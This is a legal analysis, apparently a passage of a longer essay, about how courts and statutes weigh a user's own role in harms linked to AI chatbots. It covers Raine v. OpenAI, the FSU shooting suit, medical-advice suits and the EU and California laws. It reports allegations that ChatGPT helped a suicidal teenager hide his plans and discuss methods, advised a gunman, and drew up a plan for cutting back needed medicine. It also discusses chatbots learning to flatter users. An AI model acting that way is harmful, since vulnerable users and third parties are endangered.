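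The company's other defences concern what the man did. Manufacturers have to design for foreseeable misuse, such as people standing on chairs to change a light bulb. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. The company might also argue that his decision to stop the medicine was an intervening cause, a later act that comes between its mistake and the harm. Such an act ends the company's liability only if it was unforeseeable enough, and it usually doesn't if the company had a duty to guard against it. Comparative fault is a more limited defence, which lets a jury divide the loss according to each side's share of fault.

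The same decision by the user can therefore have very different legal effects:

| How the court sees the man's decision to follow the answer | Effect on his claim |
|---|---|
| So extraordinary that the company couldn't have foreseen it | The claim fails |
| Foreseeable, but careless | He receives less, or in some states nothing |
| Foreseeable, and something a safe design would have allowed for | It helps to prove the defect |

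A jury could decide that the company should have expected people to follow medical advice without checking it, and also that this man was careless to do so. He would then win, but receive less in damages.

### How the user's share changes an award

Suppose a jury values the man's loss at $1,000,000 and finds him 60% at fault. In California, fault only reduces damages:

award = loss × (1 − user's share of fault) = $1,000,000 × 0.4 = $400,000

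California adopted this rule for negligence in 1975 and extended it to defective products in 1978. Since Florida changed its law in 2023, most claimants there who are more than 50% at fault for their own injury get nothing.

| User's share of fault | Award in California | Award in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 51% | $490,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $0 |

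In Florida, a claimant who is more than 50% at fault normally recovers nothing for negligence, so a claimant with $1 million in damages can lose $500,000 if the jury sets their share of fault at 51% instead of 50%. A company sued there has a strong reason to go through the chat history and show the jury every time the user asked again, ignored a caution or reworded the question. A few states are harsher, including Maryland, where any carelessness by the claimant normally defeats a negligence claim.

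Juries have no formula for setting percentages of fault. In the punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators assigned an average of 36% of the responsibility for a selfish choice to the AI that had advised it and 64% to the person. A jury that divided fault the same way would award the man $360,000 in California and nothing in Florida. But those evaluators heard nothing about whether a company had tested its product badly, and such evidence would take up much of a trial.

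### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They make seven claims in their amended complaint. Two are for strict liability, one for defective design and one for failure to warn, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The other three are for unfair business practices, the family's own loss, and claims that Adam could have brought if he had lived.

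Raine and Raine allege that Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and told it he was thinking about suicide. They say ChatGPT presented itself as the one who truly understood him, urged him to hide a sign of his plans from his family, gave him technical information about methods, and offered to draft a suicide note. By their account, his use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025.

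The parents treat all this participation as evidence against OpenAI. They argue that a teenager who confides in a chatbot and keeps returning is using it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that the company designed it to encourage this. They allege that ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it never to "change or quit the conversation", while also instructing it not to encourage self-harm. OpenAI's own systems allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The parents also cite ChatGPT's refusal of requests that might infringe copyright as proof that a safer design was possible.

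The complaint gives two different dates for the end of the refusals, May 2024, which was four months before Adam became a regular user, and February 2025. The later date would help the parents more because they say his use increased sharply after it. But a teenager in growing distress might have used ChatGPT more regardless of its instructions.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company cited Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI's lawyers added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot that people around him ignored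 his cries for help.

OpenAI also argued, in a filing quoted by Futurism, that any harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. The family would get nothing if misuse caused the harm "in whole", but could get a smaller award if misuse caused it "in part". Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* accordingly lists comparative fault as well as misuse among the company's defences. In support, OpenAI cited its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for people under 18. Its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports.

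The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, he said that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

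The terms of use seem a weak basis for a complete defence. A company has to think of a use before it can ban it, so the ban is evidence that OpenAI foresaw conversations about suicide. California also lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most of the minors' contracts. The terms could matter more to comparative fault, for instance if Adam knew he was getting around a safeguard. But California juries judge a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, which would limit how much fault they could fairly assign to a distressed 16-year-old.

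The 100 referrals help OpenAI more, because they show that ChatGPT did not simply encourage Adam. They also show that it repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation. Much of the case may therefore depend on causation. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle this, since a product can be a substantial factor in a death without being the only one. If he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, however, it wasn't a cause. The chat logs can't establish whether he would have, because they record only what he and ChatGPT wrote.

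No jury has yet weighed these arguments, and no court has accepted or rejected the misuse defence in Raine. In early February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge is assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order includes the Raines' suit (Superior Court of California, 2026). Coordination puts the shared questions before one judge in San Francisco, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains, though the plaintiffs in each case must still prove what ChatGPT said to the person involved. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

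### The Florida State University shooting

Comparative fault has no obvious role when the person harmed never used the chatbot. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and seriously wounded five. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, who worked for a food company that served the campus. In May 2026 his widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, in federal court. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting* reported that month that Ikner had pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges.

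Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months, sent it photographs of guns and got advice on using them. She says the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human" to see that he was planning an attack. She argues that OpenAI should have built a chatbot that refused to take part in such discussions and passed them to a person who could decide whether to call the police.

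OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesman said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and hadn't encouraged anything illegal. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

American law partly supports the argument about warning. People generally have no duty to protect one person from another unless they have a special relationship with one of them. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But ChatGPT isn't a therapist, and Florida's courts don't have to follow California's.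 A duty to report would also produce many false alarms, because most people who ask about guns have innocent reasons.

But the lack of a duty to warn addresses only part of Joshi's complaint. She also alleges that ChatGPT gave help that a safer design would have withheld. A company can have a duty to the public to design its product carefully even if it has no duty to warn anyone. On this claim, OpenAI's stronger arguments are that nobody could foresee the crime from the questions, and that the gunman's decision was an intervening cause. Joshi will also have to link ChatGPT's answers to the deaths. By her own account, the shotgun that ChatGPT explained to the gunman shortly before the attack failed to fire, and he used a handgun that he had asked about earlier.

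A company's argument that it did not know about a danger would be weaker if someone had warned it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within days a Californian judge ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended for the time being (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The emergency order did not decide who was liable, but it shows that a court may be more willing to act when there is a named user, a named target and a simple precaution, such as keeping an account closed.

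The shooting has led to other legal actions too. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT in April and brought a broader civil suit against OpenAI in June. In September he asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models until it added more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Blaming the user is a weak defense against that request, because a court doesn't have to divide up a past loss to order a change in future conduct.

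### When one user harms both himself and someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the two deaths have led to separate lawsuits. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a suit in California's state courts centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal suit by Soelberg's estate centres on whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's suit because he doubted that the state case would settle everything in it.

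The two suits concern the same man and chatbot, but his participation affects them differently. In his estate's suit, a jury could reduce the award by his share of the fault, if it thinks he was well enough to be at fault. In the suit over Adams's death, nothing he typed can count as her fault, so OpenAI would have to argue that his act was an intervening cause or that he should bear most of the loss.

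California has a special rule for dividing a loss among several wrongdoers. Each can have to pay all of the economic loss, such as lost income, but only its own share of the rest, such as a family's loss of companionship. Suppose that in a killing of this kind a jury puts the economic loss at $300,000 and the rest at $700,000, and finds the killer 90% at fault and the company 10%. If the killer left no money, the company would owe the whole $300,000 and 10% of the $700,000, or $370,000 in all. (These numbers are invented and predict nothing about the Adams case.)

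Suicide raises an extra difficulty for the estate, as it does for the Raines. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause that ended everyone else's liability. They made exceptions, such as when the defendant's wrong had left the person unable to resist the impulse, or when the defendant had taken charge of the person's care, as a hospital does. The families' lawyers may need to show that such an exception covers chatbots, or persuade courts that the rule shouldn't apply to a product that discussed the suicide beforehand.

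### Whether the law protects a chatbot's answers as speech

OpenAI has also cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, in its defense against Joshi's suit. She replied in October 2026 that it doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts treat a chatbot's answers like the contents of a book, claims about what it told someone would become much harder to win.

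The leading ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after using the companion app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's founders and Google. In May 2025 the federal judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage of the case. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) therefore overstates the decision in its title. The judge also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Under that argument, users' participation is a reason to protect the chatbot's answers, because a person who asks for something is a willing listener. The parties agreed to settle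 in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, may also protect companies. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, which is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. Particle.news lists it among OpenAI's defences in Raine. Joshi argues in advance that it can't apply, because ChatGPT composes its own answers. That seems right for advice the chatbot wrote, but a company might have a better case where the chatbot only repeated or tidied up what the user had typed.

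### Bad advice and the deployer's duty to get it right

Some newer suits are closer to the case of the man and his medicine. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The same month Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to users' mental health.

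It is harder to argue misuse when someone asked a health question and followed the answer. Comparative fault could matter more, since a jury might think a careful adult would have called a doctor before changing a prescription. The pastor's lawyers might answer that confident advice makes people put off calling.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a user who could have checked a chatbot's answer and didn't. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible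 for its own actions, and called the idea "a remarkable submission".

The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently given inaccurate information. It did not fault Moffatt for failing to follow the link, because it saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it applies better to answers about a deployer's own services than to general advice. Air Canada knew its refund policy and could have checked what its chatbot said about it, whereas OpenAI doesn't have the right answer to every medical question. Still, a business that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions should expect to be held responsible for the answers, no matter who trained the model.

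### What the statutes say about the user

Courts have had to apply old rules to all these cases, but legislators in Europe and California have passed some newer ones. They treat the user's participation differently:

| Law | Effect of the user's participation |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | No exception for influence the user asked for |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person's fault can reduce or cancel compensation, but companies must allow for foreseeable misuse |
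| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Long and emotional use is a foreseeable fact that companies must design for |
| California's AB 316, on AI autonomy | Companies can still raise it as a defence or a reason to pay less |

The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, but not this one. The ban covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

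1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

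A separate ban covers systems that harmfully distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it might be easier to apply to a companion app that harms teenagers. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't itself give victims compensation.

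The word "purposefully" may not exclude a chatbot that learned to flatter people by accident, because the second condition can be met by effect alone. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because those techniques succeed with the people who rate their answers, and approval can train a chatbot to agree in a similar way. The other conditions would still exclude most everyday cases. A cruel message to a partner is probably not significant harm, and neither is the minute and a half that a companion app gained by hinting at one more thing to say. A user's request also makes the third condition harder to prove, since someone who asks for help with an angry message might have sent one anyway.

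The Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, deals with compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers both physical injury and medically recognised psychological injury. It doesn't cover hurt feelings, or lost wages unless they result from an injury or damage to property, so the partner in the earlier examples would get no compensation under it.

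Under Article 13, a court may reduce or cancel the company's liability if the injured person's own fault helped to cause the damage. The Directive sets no threshold like Florida's 50% and leaves the size of the reduction to national law. The user's behaviour also matters earlier, when the court decides whether the product is defective, because it must consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. The Directive also forbids contract terms that limit or exclude the company's liability to the injured person.

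The rule is different when someone other than the victim contributed. If a chatbot's defect and a user's act together injured a third person, the user's act wouldn't reduce what the company owed that person, though the company might be able to recover some of the money from the user. A European victim would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but unlike Joshi in Florida, wouldn't then have to argue about how much of the loss the user was responsible for.

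California's governor signed SB 243 and AB 316 in October 2025, and both took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to protect Adam Raine. SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. It is debatable whether a general assistant like ChatGPT meets the definition, because many people use it for both work and company.

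As signed, SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and they must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

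These duties require companies to prepare for users who confide in a chatbot and talk to it for hours. The required precautions are modest. Someone who talked for four hours without stopping, about as long as Adam allegedly spent on ChatGPT each day by March 2025, might see only one reminder. Because the reminder duty covers only users the company knows are minors, a company with poor age checks would have to send fewer reminders.

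Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, and it is California's answer to the idea that nobody is responsible when a machine is unpredictable. But the statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If the man in the first example sued in California, the company couldn't argue that its chatbot had acted on its own when it told him to stop his medicine, but it could still argue that he should have asked his doctor.
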